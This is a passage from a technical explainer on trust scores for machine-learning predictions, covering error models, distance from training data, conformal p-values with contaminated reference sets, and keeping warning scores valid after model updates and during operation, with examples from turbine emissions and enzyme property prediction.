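| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 7.50 | 128,825 | 6.87 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 8.88 | 9,346 | 5.95 |

On the turbine with measured emissions, errors increased as trust fell, but only 72 of 6,473 predictions were rated below high trust. On the other turbines, more than half were, and the prediction ranges were several times wider. This is encouraging because it shows that the system responds to a change of turbine. But nobody measured emissions on those turbines, so it is unknown whether low-trust predictions were less accurate than high-trust ones.

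On the other turbines, low-trust predictions were on average slightly closer to the training data than high-trust ones. Potts and colleagues conclude that distance alone isn't enough to judge reliability. The error model may instead have learned to give distance too little weight, because distance mattered little on the turbine it was trained on. Only emissions measurements from more turbines could show which explanation is right.

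The same thing could easily happen with enzymes. Suppose all the enzymes used to fit an error model have distances between 1 and 3, and the typical error is 3 degrees throughout that range. The model would learn that distance is irrelevant and predict an error of 3 degrees for a foreign enzyme at a distance of 12. Decision trees have a further limitation. Each tree sorts cases by cut-off values learned from the fitting data, so its prediction is the same at every distance beyond the last cut-off.

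An engineer can reduce this risk by leaving out one enzyme family at a time, training the ensemble on the rest, and recording its errors on the omitted family. If she adds these cases to the error model's data, the model can learn how errors grow with distance from the ensemble's training data. This is plausible because, in the protein complexes that Graber and colleagues studied, errors rose steadily as whole families became less similar to the training data. The error model could still fail on a family that differs in a new way.

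Merging has advantages. An expected error in degrees is easier to use than three scores on different scales, and the laboratory needs only one threshold. A trained error model can also learn combinations, such as disagreement that matters only for long sequences, and ignore signals that don't help. But merging hides the reason for an alarm. From a trust score of 40 alone, the laboratory can't tell whether to correct a record, measure an enzyme again or collect data on a new family.

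A system can give the laboratory both the merged score and the separate signals behind it, as Potts and colleagues do. In one example, a prediction has a trust score of 65, and the report lists moderate disagreement between the models, moderate predictive uncertainty and low confidence as reasons. The input's distance from the training data is unremarkable and no feature is out of range, so an operator would have little reason to suspect a strange input.

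Testing the epistemic and noise parts of predictive uncertainty separately is just as important. NVIDIA warns that total uncertainty can flag unfamiliar inputs well even when most of that ability comes from the noise term. A developer who tested only the total might use the epistemic part to choose new experiments, although it had contributed little to the test result.

### Keeping the scores valid

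After an update to the ensemble, the engineer has to redo the table of error rates, set new thresholds and recompute any score that uses the networks' internal features. Scores that don't use the ensemble, such as density, need replacing only if the training data change. If the update adds new families to the training data, the old density score will flag them needlessly.

A more accurate version can have worse warning scores. According to NVIDIA, calibration and the ranking of errors can peak at different points in training, and both can get worse while the training loss is still improving. The engineer should therefore test each version on the same held-out enzymes, including some from unfamiliar families. For language models, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* concludes that common scores such as semantic entropy have no guarantee that still holds when the model,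 prompt or subject area changes.

Regulators also expect checks to continue after a system enters service. In a paper on its approach to AI in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the evidence it wants for AI-based systems includes operational monitoring and change management. The amount of evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

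The reference set also needs checking. If it still describes normal cases, about 5% of ordinary enzymes will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 12% of last month's enzymes did, either bad cases have become common or normal cases have drifted away from the reference set. Inspecting some of the flagged enzymes should show which. Replacing the old reference cases with last month's would stop the alarms in both situations, and could make a fault such as the miscalibrated pH meter count as normal. Keeping a dated copy of the old set lets the engineer see how far normal cases have drifted.

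Unnoticed anomalies in the reference set usually make p-values too high. In the earlier example, the p-value was 0.005 because 4 of 999 reference cases were at least as extreme as the new enzyme. If another 50 of the 999 are unnoticed anomalies with even higher scores, the p-value becomes 55/1,000 = 0.055, and the enzyme is no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.05. Bashari, Sesia and Romano found this effect on nine datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). The effect can reverse if the anomalies have lower scores than the normal cases, but they consider that uncommon in practice.

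Deleting the most suspicious reference cases without checking them causes the opposite error, too many false alarms. If all 999 cases are normal and the engineer deletes the 50 with the highest scores, a threshold of 0.005 will flag about 5.4% of ordinary enzymes instead of 0.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having an expert examine perhaps the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed anomalies. In their experiments, this detected more outliers and kept false alarms under control.

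The laboratory's decisions can also distort later tests. If it measures only the enzymes it flagged, all its new labels come from doubtful outputs, and it never learns how often the accepted ones were wrong. Measuring a small random share of the accepted outputs prevents this. Even with this check, a score tuned on accidental failures may miss inputs designed to evade it.
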